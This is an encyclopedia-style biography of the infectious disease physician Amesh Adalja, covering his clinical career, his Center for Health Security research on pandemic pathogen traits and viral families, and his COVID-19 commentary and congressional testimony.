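# Amesh Adalja: medical career, pandemic preparedness work and comments on AI and biological risk

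## Medical training and practice in Pittsburgh, to 2017

Amesh Adalja is an American physician who practises infectious disease, critical care and emergency medicine in and around Pittsburgh. He is also a senior scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a think tank in Baltimore that works on epidemics and biological weapons. He has written and spoken about AI and biology, a subject that comes up in debates about AI risk because of the fear that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. His staff biography at the center, *Amesh Adalja, MD, FIDSA*, lists a publication on AI and the future of medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, diagnostic tests or devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Biosecurity, the wider field, means measures to prevent, detect and respond to the accidental or deliberate release of harmful biological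 agents.

### From industrial management to medicine

Adalja grew up in Butler, a small city north of Pittsburgh, and entered Carnegie Mellon University with college credits from high school. He graduated at 19 with a degree in industrial management; the university's profile of him, *Alumni Spotlight* (Hartle, 2020), gives his class year as 1995. He then took a finance job in New York City, which bored him. *Pittsburgh-based Dr. Amesh Adalja cherishes role as voice of the pandemic* (Guggenheimer, 2021) reports that Joseph McCormick's *Level 4*, a book about disease detectives at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), drew him back to medicine.

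The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine rejected Adalja, who told Guggenheimer that finishing college at 19 had left some C grades on his transcript. He received his MD in 2002 from the American University of the Caribbean School of Medicine in St. Maarten, then returned to Pittsburgh for a combined residency in internal medicine and emergency medicine at Allegheny General Hospital. He became chief resident and sat on the hospital's infection control committee. David Rottinghaus, an emergency physician who supervised him there, said it was "like having another attending physician around", meaning a senior doctor in charge. The quote comes from a friendly newspaper profile, though Rottinghaus had seen his work firsthand.

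Two fellowships at the University of Pittsburgh followed, one in infectious diseases, where Adalja was chief fellow, and one in critical care medicine.

Sources give different dates for Adalja's years in Pittsburgh because they refer to different posts. Guggenheimer's dates, 2007 to 2017, cover his employment at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC), which runs the hospitals. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's dates, 2010 through 2017, cover his faculty appointment as clinical assistant professor at the university's medical school. He most probably spent the three years between the two starting dates in his fellowships, since he graduated in 2002 and a combined residency in internal and emergency medicine normally takes five years.

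Coursera's *Amesh A. Adalja, MD, FACP*, a biography from his years at UPMC, lists him as a clinical assistant professor of both critical care medicine and emergency medicine and an adjunct instructor in the infectious diseases division.

### Four board certifications

Adalja is board-certified in internal medicine, emergency medicine, infectious diseases and critical care medicine. Specialty boards certify doctors who have completed the relevant training and passed the board's examinations. This certification is separate from the state licence that allows an American doctor to practise.

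Internal medicine covers the diagnosis and non-surgical treatment of adults, including hospital patients with several illnesses at once. Emergency physicians see undiagnosed patients, sort them by urgency and stabilise the worst cases within minutes. Infectious disease specialists work out which organism is causing an illness and which drug will act on it, and they advise hospitals on whom to isolate. Critical care physicians treat patients in intensive care units with mechanical ventilation, drugs to maintain blood pressure and support for failing kidneys.

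Botulism shows why it helps to have all four in one person. *Latest Clinical Information On Bioterrorism Threats*, from the UPMC Center for Health Security, announced that Adalja, Eric Toner and Tom Inglesby had reviewed the treatment of five diseases, including botulism, for the New England Journal of Medicine. The toxin paralyses muscles, eventually including those used for breathing. The first victims of an attack or a contaminated food would arrive at an emergency department with drooping eyelids and slurred speech, which a busy doctor could mistake for a stroke. Someone has to suspect the toxin, get antitoxin from the health authorities and start asking what the patients ate. A patient may then need a ventilator for weeks. With fifty such patients the ventilators may run out, and decisions in the emergency department then depend on how many more patients the intensive care unit can take.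 A doctor who works in both places can anticipate that problem while working in either.

Rottinghaus, who by 2021 was chief medical officer of the Butler Health System, called the four certifications "incredibly rare." Rottinghaus said Adalja used them to cover the intensive care unit at Butler Memorial Hospital, work emergency shifts a few days a month, and occasionally cover the infectious disease service.

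All of this training is clinical. "Infectious disease physician" describes Adalja more accurately than "epidemiologist", the label used by NEXTpittsburgh and in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh Ebola expert Amesh Adalja in demand all over the world* (2014). Epidemiologists study how disease moves through populations and usually have a degree in the subject. Adalja's degrees are a BS in industrial management and an MD.

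### Haiti and the HIV Commission

After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Adalja treated patients there with PA-1, a Disaster Medical Assistance Team. These teams belong to the National Disaster Medical System, a US Department of Health and Human Services programme that sends clinicians to places where a disaster has overwhelmed local care. The programme later selected him for its mobile acute care strike team. In Pittsburgh, he joined the county's Medical Reserve Corps and served as a medical branch director in UPMC's emergency coordination center.

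Pittsburgh's city council created the HIV Commission in 2012. The City of Pittsburgh's *About Us* lists its purposes as improving communication among organisations that serve people with HIV or at high risk of it, assessing what prevention and treatment programmes need, and advising the city's leaders. By October 2014, Adalja had joined as one of three new members from UPMC. Another, the infectious disease programme manager Bethany Blackburn, told Hydzik, in *City of Pittsburgh Appoints Three UPMC experts to its HIV Commission*, that the number of HIV patients aged 18 to 24 at her clinic had risen 24 percent between 2012 and 2013. Adalja's own statement was about finding new cases, interrupting transmission, and connecting infected people with someone who can treat them.

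Adalja served as an ordinary member. When he was appointed, Charles Christen of the Pittsburgh AIDS Task Force chaired the 30-person commission. A later list, the City of Pittsburgh's *Commissioners*, names Linda Frank as chair and Adalja as a commissioner.

### The Center for Health Security

Adalja also had a policy job alongside his hospital work, at an organisation that has had four names and changed hosts twice. D. A. Henderson, the physician who led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded it in 1998 as the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Our History* describes the organisation as the first nongovernment body to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. Its best-known early project was Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which participants acted out the response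 to a covert smallpox attack on the United States. By the Center's account, Dark Winter strongly influenced the government's decision to buy a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine.

In September 2003 the leaders, Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby, announced that they were leaving Johns Hopkins for UPMC and taking most of the staff. UPMC had approached them with what the old center called a "generous endowment". According to CIDRAP News' *Johns Hopkins biodefense experts head in new direction* (2003), they also moved because they thought the group needed to at least double in size and work directly with hospitals and local preparedness programmes. UPMC (2003) offered its hospital system as a place to test ideas that had until then existed mainly on paper. The new Center for Biosecurity of UPMC opened that November. It kept its headquarters in Baltimore and had offices in Pittsburgh and Washington.

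Adalja was still a resident at that point. The earliest dated evidence of him at the Center is a staff list in an annual report from the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC (2011), which gives his title as Associate. He therefore joined by 2011, and perhaps a year or so earlier, when the faculty post began.

| Period | Name | Host | Adalja's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2003 | Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies | Johns Hopkins University | Medical student, then resident |
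| 2003–2013 | Center for Biosecurity of UPMC | UPMC | Associate by 2011 |
| 2013–2017 | UPMC Center for Health Security | UPMC | Senior Associate by 2014 |
| From January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health | Senior Scholar |

The Center for Biosecurity of UPMC became the UPMC Center for Health Security in 2013, and its emphasis changed too. The *Annual Report 2011-2012* (2012) gave its mission as strengthening "US national security and resilience" against epidemics, biological threats and nuclear disasters. The *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) gave it as protecting people's health from epidemics and disasters. The mission no longer mentioned national security, although the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security were still among the funders. Medical countermeasures remained a large part of the work. One project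 from 2014 to 2016 advised the Food and Drug Administration on how to talk about them in an emergency, on the grounds that a drug or vaccine saves few lives if the public does not trust the people handing it out.

### Ebola, 2014

Adalja first did sustained media work during the Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia, after an infected traveller reached Dallas and a few further infections followed. The Post-Gazette reported that on October 24, 2014, he discussed a new case in New York on CNN at 6:35 a.m., then appeared on Al Jazeera America at 7:20 and in a Wall Street Journal video at noon. He also posted each development on Twitter and wrote about the epidemic on his blog, Tracking Zebra.

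Adalja consistently said that Ebola spreads through the bodily fluids of people who already have symptoms, so most Americans had very little to fear from it. He told the BBC that hazmat suits would not be of much use except as Halloween costumes. "It is scary and deadly, but not very contagious," he told the Butler Eagle in *Doctor leads the fight*. He was referring to ordinary contact in the United States, at a time when the disease had already killed nearly 5,000 people in West Africa. Events bore out his judgement, and the 2015–16 annual report describes the Dallas transmission as limited.

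CBS News' *Would A Travel Ban Save More People From Ebola?* reports that Adalja believes Ebola cannot become airborne, but its quotation from him is less definite. He said that "even if it could", there would "probably" be a trade-off between how the virus spreads and how deadly it is.

Late that October, Adalja attended a White House event at which President Obama thanked health workers who had gone to fight the epidemic. Adalja had not been to West Africa. He told the Butler Eagle that he was invited for "communicating effectively about Ebola", and the newspaper reported that he had visited four times before to present his work to the national security staff.

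UPMC, his employer, declined to let the local press interview him about Ebola. A spokeswoman, Wendy Zellner, told the Post-Gazette that the interviews caused "a lot of friction". She said that infectious disease was his field, but that when he discussed what hospitals were doing or should do, he was talking about operational decisions that belonged to other people. He had just published an article in Time magazine that questioned whether hospitals were ready. His policy job was preparedness, so he could hardly avoid the subject, but UPMC ran hospitals and paid for that job, which made his comments awkward for the company.

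Separately from these interviews, the UPMC Center for Health Security (2015) reported that in response to Ebola it had led a seminar for congressional staff and published several pieces, including a primer for clinicians and an assessment of the travel restrictions then under discussion.

### The return to Johns Hopkins

In January 2017 the Center returned to Johns Hopkins, as part of the Bloomberg School of Public Health. Adalja's UPMC employment and clinical assistant professorship both ended that year, and his title became Senior Scholar. Nothing suggests that he applied for a different job, and the main change was the Center's host. He had been on its staff for at least five years, Inglesby stayed on as director, and the headquarters had been in Baltimore all along.

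The Center's finances changed more than Adalja's duties did. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on both biosecurity and the risks of advanced AI, explains its three-year, $16 million grant to the Center in *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017). About $1.3 million a year of the grant would partly replace unrestricted money that UPMC had been providing. Open Philanthropy expected the Center's annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million. It argued that reliance on government grants had limited the Center's independence, and it wanted the staff to be free to make more candid recommendations. It also wanted more work on the most extreme pandemic risks, a subject on which Adalja later published.

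Adalja kept an adjunct post at the University of Pittsburgh, went on seeing patients in Butler and Pittsburgh, and did not move to Baltimore. When Guggenheimer interviewed him in March 2021, he had worked all weekend in hospital and had a night shift ahead. He thought reporters valued his clinical work because, after explaining government policy, he could tell them what was going on "in the hospital I was at yesterday".

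## Research on pandemic threats and how to prepare for them

In February 2017, a month after the Center moved back to Johns Hopkins, Adalja and his colleague Sanjana Ravi published a paper advising the new administration on how the government develops and buys medical countermeasures. Much of Adalja's later research addresses which diseases to spend money on and how much anyone can usefully do before a new disease appears, two questions the paper mostly left open.

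### The countermeasure system, 2017

Several US agencies share the work on medical countermeasures for biological threats. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) drives early research. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) helps develop promising products and buys some of them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which products to approve, and the Defense Department runs its own programme for troops. In *Strengthening the US Medical Countermeasure Enterprise for Biological Threats*, Ravi and Adalja (2017) credited these agencies with moving quickly on Ebola in 2014 and buying four million more doses of a newer smallpox vaccine that year.

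They complained mainly about the economics. Getting a countermeasure from the laboratory to a licence typically takes up to a decade or longer and costs close to a billion dollars, and the government is the only likely buyer of an anthrax drug. Late-stage development costs the most, and products have tended to stall there. Researchers also can't ethically test a drug by exposing volunteers to a lethal agent. The FDA can accept animal evidence instead, but researchers still lacked validated animal models for several high-priority diseases.

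Ravi and Adalja made five recommendations:

- Fund basic research and "platform" technologies, meaning methods that developers can reuse for one disease after another.
- Give priority to drug-resistant infections, including unconventional treatments such as bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria.
- Improve the incentives for companies.
- Prepare animal models, trial sites and staff for testing products in an emergency.
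- Settle how the United States shares countermeasures with other countries, after legal trouble over donations in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

They also asked for more FDA reviewers, because one of the incentives would require faster reviews. Congress had just created a voucher that entitles the maker of a biodefence product to an FDA review in six months instead of the typical ten.

They also endorsed the goal, set by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, of having a licensed vaccine within six months of identifying a new threat. The first COVID-19 vaccines later took far less than a decade but still missed that goal. It took about eleven months to get from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation, which has a lower standard than licensing.

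Apart from drug resistance, Ravi and Adalja did not rank one threat above another, but federal spending favoured some over others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the health department committed nearly $5 billion to countermeasures from fiscal 2015 through 2021, excluding COVID-19 funding. Most of it went on anthrax and smallpox.

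### The traits of a pandemic pathogen

Later in 2017, Monica Schoch-Spana, Anita Cicero, Adalja and others published a working definition of a global catastrophic biological risk. It is the risk of a biological event so severe that governments and societies could not contain the damage with their ordinary means. The event could start in nature, in a laboratory accident or in an attack. Because the definition depends on what people can control, a good vaccine can take a disease out of the category even if the germ stays the same.

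In *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens*, Adalja, Watson and colleagues (2018) next examined which microbes could cause a pandemic, without limiting the search to those already considered threats. Adalja directed the project. The team searched the literature on every class of microbe and on diseases of both animals and people, then interviewed more than 120 experts from universities, industry and government. In November 2017 it presented its preliminary analysis to many of them at a meeting in Baltimore. Open Philanthropy funded the whole project, but the conclusions are the Center's own. They amount to organised expert judgement, as nobody tested how well the traits predict by checking them against a set of past outbreaks.

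The team expected a pathogen of this kind to have most of the following:

- efficient spread from person to person, most likely through the air people breathe
- a death rate high enough to matter
- a population with little or no immunity
- some means of evading the immune system
- no effective countermeasure that is widely available

Spread before symptoms, or from people who are only mildly ill, makes things worse, because those people go on working and travelling.

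The 1918 influenza fits nearly all of this description. Influenza spreads by the respiratory route, is contagious before symptoms begin, and often causes only mild illness. Few people had useful immunity to the new strain, and doctors had neither an antiviral nor an effective vaccine. About 2.5 percent of reported cases were fatal. If a third of today's eight billion people caught a disease that deadly, roughly 67 million would die. Adalja and colleagues called the 1918 pandemic the closest the modern era has come to a global catastrophe of this kind.

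Cholera fails the test, although it can kill quickly and cause explosive outbreaks. It spreads mainly through water and food contaminated with faeces, so even basic sanitation can stop it. Fluids save most patients who get them in time, and antibiotics help. Cholera does fit in one respect, since many infected people have few symptoms but still shed the bacterium. The team attributed Yemen's record-breaking 2017 cholera outbreak largely to the war.

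Yemen also points to a weakness in the approach, since a pathogen's traits may account for only part of the danger. Some of the experts thought that human factors, such as political mistakes, misread data and hospitals without spare ventilators, would matter more than any property of the pathogen. The team accepted that such failures could turn a less dangerous pathogen into a catastrophe.

### Why respiratory RNA viruses

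The team put respiratory spread first mainly because it is much harder to interrupt. Gloves and gowns can interrupt a disease that spreads through blood. Insects carry some diseases a long way, but usually only where the insects can live.

Viruses ranked above other microbes as pandemic threats partly because they are harder to treat. Doctors have had antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria since the 1930s and 1940s, but no comparable drug exists for viruses. Most fungi grow poorly at the body temperature of mammals. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause "mad cow disease", spread among people only in extraordinary circumstances. Viruses also multiply fast and accumulate mutations, particularly those with genomes made of RNA, which is less stable than DNA.

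The team's rules have exceptions. Smallpox was one of the worst diseases in history, even though it was caused by a DNA virus and was not contagious during its incubation period. The team acknowledged such exceptions and warned against applying its rules too strictly.

In May 2018, about nineteen months before COVID-19 appeared, Adalja's team listed the virus groups it thought most likely to produce a catastrophe: influenza viruses, coronaviruses, paramyxoviruses (such as measles), pneumoviruses (such as respiratory syncytial virus, or RSV) and picornaviruses (such as the rhinoviruses that cause colds). The team also complained that nobody was running systematic laboratory surveillance of coronavirus infections in people. It deserves credit for both points, but not for predicting COVID-19, because the experts it consulted almost unanimously ranked influenza A first, and coronaviruses had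 already caused SARS and MERS.

### The argument about lists

American biodefence developed around lists of named agents, drawn from old weapons programmes and recent outbreaks. Adalja and colleagues objected that a list cannot include a disease nobody has seen. They also thought that people come to treat a list meant as a starting point as the complete set of threats. Politics, they added, affects what is listed, since a listed disease may attract funding. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman had already asked in 2010 whether threat lists were an obstacle to biosecurity.

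There is still a good case for lists of specific threats. A manufacturer cannot make a vaccine against "respiratory viruses", and a stockpile manager has to order a certain number of doses of a certain product. A list also lets Congress check whether anyone did the work. Adalja concedes much of this. In *A Proactive Approach to Medical Countermeasures for Infectious Disease Threats*, an essay written as the COVID-19 emergency was easing, he called Project BioShield, the federal programme that pays for countermeasures against weapons agents, "an unequivocal success". He noted that it worked largely from a list of what the Soviet Union had weaponised.

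He replies that the method suits weapons better than emerging diseases, for which no definitive list exists. When Zika arrived, funding had to wait for Congress because earlier budgets had not named the virus. The 2018 team was willing to keep lists, but wanted planners to justify each entry by the pathogen's traits and to revise the list when the evidence changed. This position is more moderate than some of the team's language, such as its reference to lists that "stultify thinking".

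Adalja and his colleagues were equally sceptical of projects, costing over $1 billion, that were then trying to catalogue as many of the world's viruses as possible. They thought this was good science but doubted it would help prepare for a pandemic, because most of those viruses will never infect a person. They preferred to identify the microbes making patients ill now, which clearly can harm people. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumonia, sepsis and encephalitis without identifying the cause.

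### Clade X, the 2019 volume and the treatment panels

On May 15, 2018, five days after releasing the report, the Center staged an exercise in Washington called Clade X. Former officials and politicians played the president's national security advisers in a day of simulated meetings, while a fictional terrorist group's engineered virus spread around the world with no vaccine available. The virus was a type of parainfluenza, from one of the groups the report had singled out. By the end of the scenario about 150 million people had died, a number based on the designers' assumptions and not a forecast. The Center concluded, among other things, that the country needed to be able to produce vaccines and drugs for a new pathogen in months instead of years. The recommendations from Clade X are the Center's, not Adalja's personal views.

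Adalja and Tom Inglesby then co-edited *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2019), part of a book series for microbiologists. Its opening chapter, by the five people who wrote the 2018 report, describes the characteristics of the microbes most likely to cause pandemics and global catastrophes.

Adalja continued to work on the traditional agents. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says he served on government panels that developed guidelines for treating plague, botulism and anthrax in mass-casualty settings.

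### From lists to viral families

The viral family approach means studying and building countermeasures for whole families of related viruses, so that some of the work is already done when an unknown member appears. Adalja's example in *A Proactive Approach to Medical Countermeasures for Infectious Disease Threats* is Nipah, a bat virus that can cause fatal brain infections. The government would fund research on the family Nipah belongs to, the paramyxoviruses, instead of on Nipah alone. He cites COVID-19 as evidence, since vaccine developers knew to target the spike protein because earlier coronavirus research had found that immunity to it was enough for protection.

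Adalja and Inglesby (2025), in *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential*, narrowed the 25 viral families that can infect humans to six. Each family has relatives in animals and members that already spread efficiently between people by the respiratory route, and there are serious gaps in the drugs and vaccines available against it. Five of the six are the groups from 2018. The sixth, the adenoviruses, has DNA genomes, so the emphasis on RNA viruses is slightly weaker than before.

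The UK Health Security Agency and the World Health Organization (WHO) have published their own ratings, which cover a wider range. *Expanding the Antimicrobial Toolbox with Therapeutic Viruses* brings these ratings together. The table lists some of them alongside the six families, with Ebola's family added for comparison.

| Family | Some members | UK rating for pandemic potential, 2025 | WHO rating for risk of an international emergency, 2024 |
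|---|---|---|---|
| Orthomyxoviridae | Influenza | High | High |
| Coronaviridae | SARS, MERS, COVID-19 | High (MERS) | High |
| Paramyxoviridae | Measles, Nipah | High (Nipah) | High (Nipah) |
| Picornaviridae | Rhinoviruses, polio | High (two enteroviruses) | Medium |
| Pneumoviridae | RSV, metapneumovirus | Medium (metapneumovirus) | Low to medium |
| Adenoviridae | Adenoviruses | Medium | None given |
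| Filoviridae (not among the six) | Ebola, Marburg | Low (Ebola) | High |

The British ratings are close to Adalja and Inglesby's choice of families, although norovirus and mpox, which belong to families they left out, also get a "medium". Much of the disagreement with the WHO is about whether to include threats that could cause an international emergency or only those that could cause a pandemic. Ebola, for example, has caused international emergencies without coming near a pandemic, which is roughly what Adalja told reporters in 2014.

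Adalja and Inglesby exclude smallpox and its relatives, which have caused terrible pandemics, because the government already stockpiles vaccines and antivirals that work across several of them. They also exclude HIV, which has killed tens of millions of people, because they are looking for new pandemics that arrive fast, and HIV's mode of transmission does not allow the same explosive growth. Focusing on fast-moving pandemics is a reasonable choice, but a ranking by total deaths would look different.

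The approach depends on how far work on one virus carries over to its relatives. Smallpox vaccines protect against related viruses. But Adalja and Inglesby note that the polio and hepatitis A vaccines have little bearing on other picornaviruses, and there are preventive products for RSV but none for its relative metapneumovirus. Knowledge of which viral protein to target and how to make the product may carry over more than the product itself.

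This may be why they ask for prototypes rather than finished stockpiles. They want vaccine, antibody and antiviral candidates for each viral family to reach phase 2 trials, the mid-sized studies that come before the large, expensive ones, and they want manufacturers to show that they can produce the vaccines and antibodies at scale. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) took a similar position that April. It asked Congress for a dedicated BARDA programme on the most dangerous viral families and said that most of the work could stop before the costly trial and manufacturing stages unless an outbreak occurred.

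Federal planning has moved the same way. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR, 2026), which oversees BARDA and the national stockpile, put about 65 percent of its estimated five-year need under emerging diseases and products that work against several threats. Pandemic influenza is still the largest single-threat item. These are estimates of need, which Congress may not fund. After COVID-19, the government also had plenty of reasons to change course apart from Adalja's work.

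### Treating the patient's immune response

Even with a good family programme, a specific drug would probably take some months to be ready. Adalja has suggested using immunomodulators in the meantime, which are drugs that act on the patient's immune system instead of the microbe. In severe infections an excessive immune response can cause much of the damage, and different microbes can set off similar responses. *Immunomodulator Stockpiling as a Means of Broad Defense From Biological Threats*, a paper of his in the journal Critical Care Explorations from around 2025, examines these drugs as protection against both biological weapons and natural epidemics and recommends ways to put the idea into practice, according to the abstract in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Publications*.

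The best evidence for this comes from COVID-19. *Disease-Causing Mechanisms and Therapeutic Targets in Infectious Diseases* reports that in RECOVERY, a large British trial, 31 percent of patients who received the immunomodulator tocilizumab died within 28 days, compared with 35 percent of those who did not. That is about one life saved for every 25 patients treated. All the patients had low oxygen and signs of inflammation, and most were also taking steroids. Suppressing the immune system can make other infections more likely, so doctors facing a new virus would still have to work out which patients would benefit.

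Two decades earlier, participants in a workshop described in the National Academies' *Treating Infectious Diseases in a Microbial World* (2006) had considered a stronger version of the idea, a single immunomodulator for all infections and all patients. They generally thought it was unrealistic "or even foolhardy", and expected such drugs to work best in particular patients and alongside treatments aimed at the microbe. Adalja's proposal is more modest, since he sees the drugs as a stopgap until something specific is available. But nobody can know in advance whether the next virus will kill in a way these drugs can prevent.

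### Genomic surveillance

Adalja's 2026 work on surveillance returns to the 2018 advice to look for what is already infecting people. Genomic surveillance means reading the genetic material of pathogens in samples such as sewage, nasal swabs or aircraft wastewater. In Houston, wastewater testing detected measles virus before anyone had reported a case. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) assessed the American programmes after a meeting of 30 specialists in April 2026, and found useful local systems but no national plan. In some cases, airport screening results do not routinely reach the nearest city.

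Targeted tests are fast, cheap and sensitive, but they detect only what they were designed to detect. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it could in principle detect an unknown or engineered virus. It costs more, usually takes at least several days, and can capture human DNA, which raises privacy problems. Most existing programmes use targeted tests, so they are poorly suited to detecting the kind of new disease that worries Adalja most.

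The more immediate problem is funding. The CDC spent about $360 million a year on wastewater monitoring from fiscal 2020 to 2025, enough for some 1,500 sites covering 45 percent of the population. Funding fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president has requested $70 million for 2027. Adalja and colleagues want funding restored to $360 million, along with a national strategy and a larger-scale trial of metagenomic sequencing. They cite a Houston programme that can do this sequencing for as little as $500 a sample. Testing two samples a week from each of a thousand sewer systems would cost about $52 million a year, if other places could match Houston's price.

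They also recommend reviewing the past five years of federally funded data to establish which outbreaks the programmes detected, and with which methods and samples. Without that review, it is hard to say whether $360 million is the right amount or how much of it should be spent on monitoring sewage.

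## Public commentary on COVID-19 and vaccine policy, 2020 to 2026

On March 3, 2020, when the world had recorded close to 90,000 cases of COVID-19, the medical journal JAMA published *Priorities for the US Health Community Responding to COVID-19*, which advised American hospitals and health officials. Adalja was the lead author, with Toner and Inglesby, also of the Center. They wrote that containing the virus had been nearly impossible from the start because it spread by the respiratory route, often caused only mild illness, and had circulated unnoticed for at least six weeks. Adalja's team had described this kind of pathogen in 2018, and much of his public commentary in the two years after the JAMA paper was about how to live with one.

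### The JAMA advice and the first year

The three told hospitals to start with the plans they had written for the 2009 influenza pandemic. They said emergency departments should isolate suspected cases, and intensive care units should find spare space, check their ventilator stocks and decide in advance how to ration care if they ran out of room. They also said nursing homes and dialysis clinics needed similar procedures. Residents of nursing homes and other long-term care facilities accounted for roughly a third of American COVID-19 deaths in the first year.

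Testing needed the most improvement. Until shortly before the article appeared, the CDC had done all the country's testing and limited it to people with symptoms who had been to China. Adalja and his co-authors wanted tests for every patient with unexplained severe pneumonia, and eventually for people with mild symptoms. They argued that only the big commercial diagnostic companies could make enough kits. Adalja disclosed investments in six companies, including the test makers Roche and Luminex, but the argument was hard to dispute because public health laboratories are not designed for testing on that scale.

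Companies began selling tests within weeks, but demand exceeded supply. At the end of July, the government's top COVID-19 advisers acknowledged to a House committee that testing was suffering delays and shortages, according to Marco News' *Dr. Anthony Fauci, other top Trump aides acknowledge delays in COVID-19 testing* (2020). The Association of American Medical Colleges' *A Road Map to Reset the Nation's Approach to the Pandemic* (2020), published that same week, listed urgent problems to fix, with shortages of supplies and drugs first and testing second. Adalja and his colleagues had correctly identified these problems in March, and the country had still not fixed them nearly five months later.

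They were more tentative about social distancing. They listed cancelling large gatherings, working from home and closing schools as options, but conceded that the historical evidence for all of these was limited. They wrote that officials would have to weigh the benefits against the harm to, for example, children who depend on school meals. In the article, they did not propose stay-at-home orders, which most states issued within about a month, or advise the public on masks, which the CDC began recommending in April.

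The paper predicted that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months to develop and manufacture, and warned that it might not work. The FDA authorised the first one in December 2020, and it worked very well. Manufacturing took longer, and not every American adult could sign up for a dose until April 2021, so the forecast was close for most people.

### "There is no covid zero"

Adalja advised organisations that had to decide whether and how to open. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists him as a member of the coronavirus advisory group of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, as an informal adviser to the International Monetary Fund, and as a consultant to various businesses and schools. A college athletics department needs to know which activities are riskier than others, so being told that it is safest to stay at home is little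 help.

In the New York Daily News in November 2021, Adalja argued that eliminating COVID-19 was impossible because the virus spreads efficiently, infects animals, and passes between people with mild symptoms or none. Smallpox, by contrast, the only human disease eradicated by vaccination, had no animal host and usually caused a visible rash. He considered the realistic aim to be to "tame the virus" so that it could not overwhelm hospitals. Guggenheimer (2021), in *Pittsburgh doctor on pandemic*, quotes his conclusion: "We will be living with this virus — there is no covid zero". Adalja wanted communities and institutions to develop "off-ramps" from masks, distancing and the routine testing of fully vaccinated people without symptoms.

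A few days later, he explained his reasons more fully in an interview with Guggenheimer (2021), *5 questions with Pittsburgh doctor on rethinking covid mitigation measures*. He said that vaccines, antibody treatments, home tests and forthcoming antiviral pills had made COVID-19 far more treatable and preventable than a year earlier. He thought people who did not feel safe with all of these would probably not feel safe in 20 years either. He limited the argument to places where anyone could easily get vaccinated.

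He also thought health authorities had been wrong from the beginning to take an "abstinence only" approach instead of harm reduction, which accepts that people will take some risks and tries to make those risks smaller. He said that when California banned outdoor dining, people ate indoors at each other's houses instead, where the virus spreads more easily. This is plausible, but he gave no figures on how many people did so. He also exaggerated when he said the COVID-19 patients in hospital were "all unvaccinated people". Vaccinated people, especially older ones, were in hospital too, although at much lower rates.

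Other specialists thought it was too soon to drop masks. The New York Times' *When can the COVID-19 masks finally come off?* (2021), published nine days after Adalja's article, gave their reasons. About 1,000 Americans were still dying each day, and some 85 percent of counties had enough transmission for the CDC to recommend indoor masks even for vaccinated people. Winter and holiday travel were coming, and younger schoolchildren had only just become eligible for vaccination. A trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages had found that promoting masks reduced cases. Above all, masks cost very little compared with closures, so Richard Stutt, who models epidemics at Cambridge, thought they should be among the last measures to go. None of the specialists quoted called for permanent masking. Linsey Marr, an expert on airborne viruses, would have dropped masks in schools a few weeks into January if transmission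 was low or moderate by then, and Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Adalja's old university, suggested February.

Adalja and his critics were closer than they appeared in headlines, since he was asking for exit plans and most of them had one. Official guidance lacked such plans. In a statement carried by KQED, the CDC advised universal indoor masking in schools regardless of vaccination status or local transmission levels, which gave schools no condition for lifting masks.

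Later events supported the critics on timing, as South Africa reported the Omicron variant four days after the Times article and more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying by late January. Adalja was right about where policy would end up. By about February 10, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians*, seven states were easing their mask rules, while the CDC still recommended masks in areas covering over 99 percent of the country. Later that month the CDC adopted new thresholds that depended largely on hospital admissions and capacity, which was much closer to what Adalja had wanted. China, the last large country to pursue zero COVID, abandoned it at the end of 2022.

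### Testimony in December 2021

Adalja testified twice within a week that December, both times stating that his opinions were his own and not necessarily those of Johns Hopkins.

On December 8 he appeared before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. His written statement, Adalja (2021), in *Biosecurity for the Future*, developed the 2018 team's advice to identify the microbes already making people ill. He called undiagnosed pneumonia, meningitis and sepsis "biological dark matter". Doctors in Wuhan had missed the first COVID-19 cases among influenza patients, which he said caused a delay of weeks. Stored blood samples from West African patients with suspected Lassa fever later showed that Ebola had been in the region for over a decade before the epidemic there. The United States found its first cases of the 2009 pandemic influenza only because the sick children happened to attend a clinic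 in a Navy study. Adalja asked Congress to direct a substantial share of its international surveillance money to ordinary hospital diagnostics, using machines that already exist, and to count this as American preparedness and not only as foreign aid.

He told the subcommittee that a few weeks' head start on COVID-19 would have saved lives. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, doubted that a couple of weeks would have made much difference, given how badly the world had handled the warning it did get. Her doubt was reasonable, since early warning helps most when a government is ready to use it, and the United States had hardly any tests for most of the roughly two months between the first reports from Wuhan and the first signs of spread at home.

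As in 2018, Adalja's objection to surveying animal viruses was mainly about priorities. Another witness, the MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt, was also sceptical, but because he thought that identifying and publishing which viruses could cause pandemics would give thousands of people the means to start one. He wanted such work stopped everywhere.

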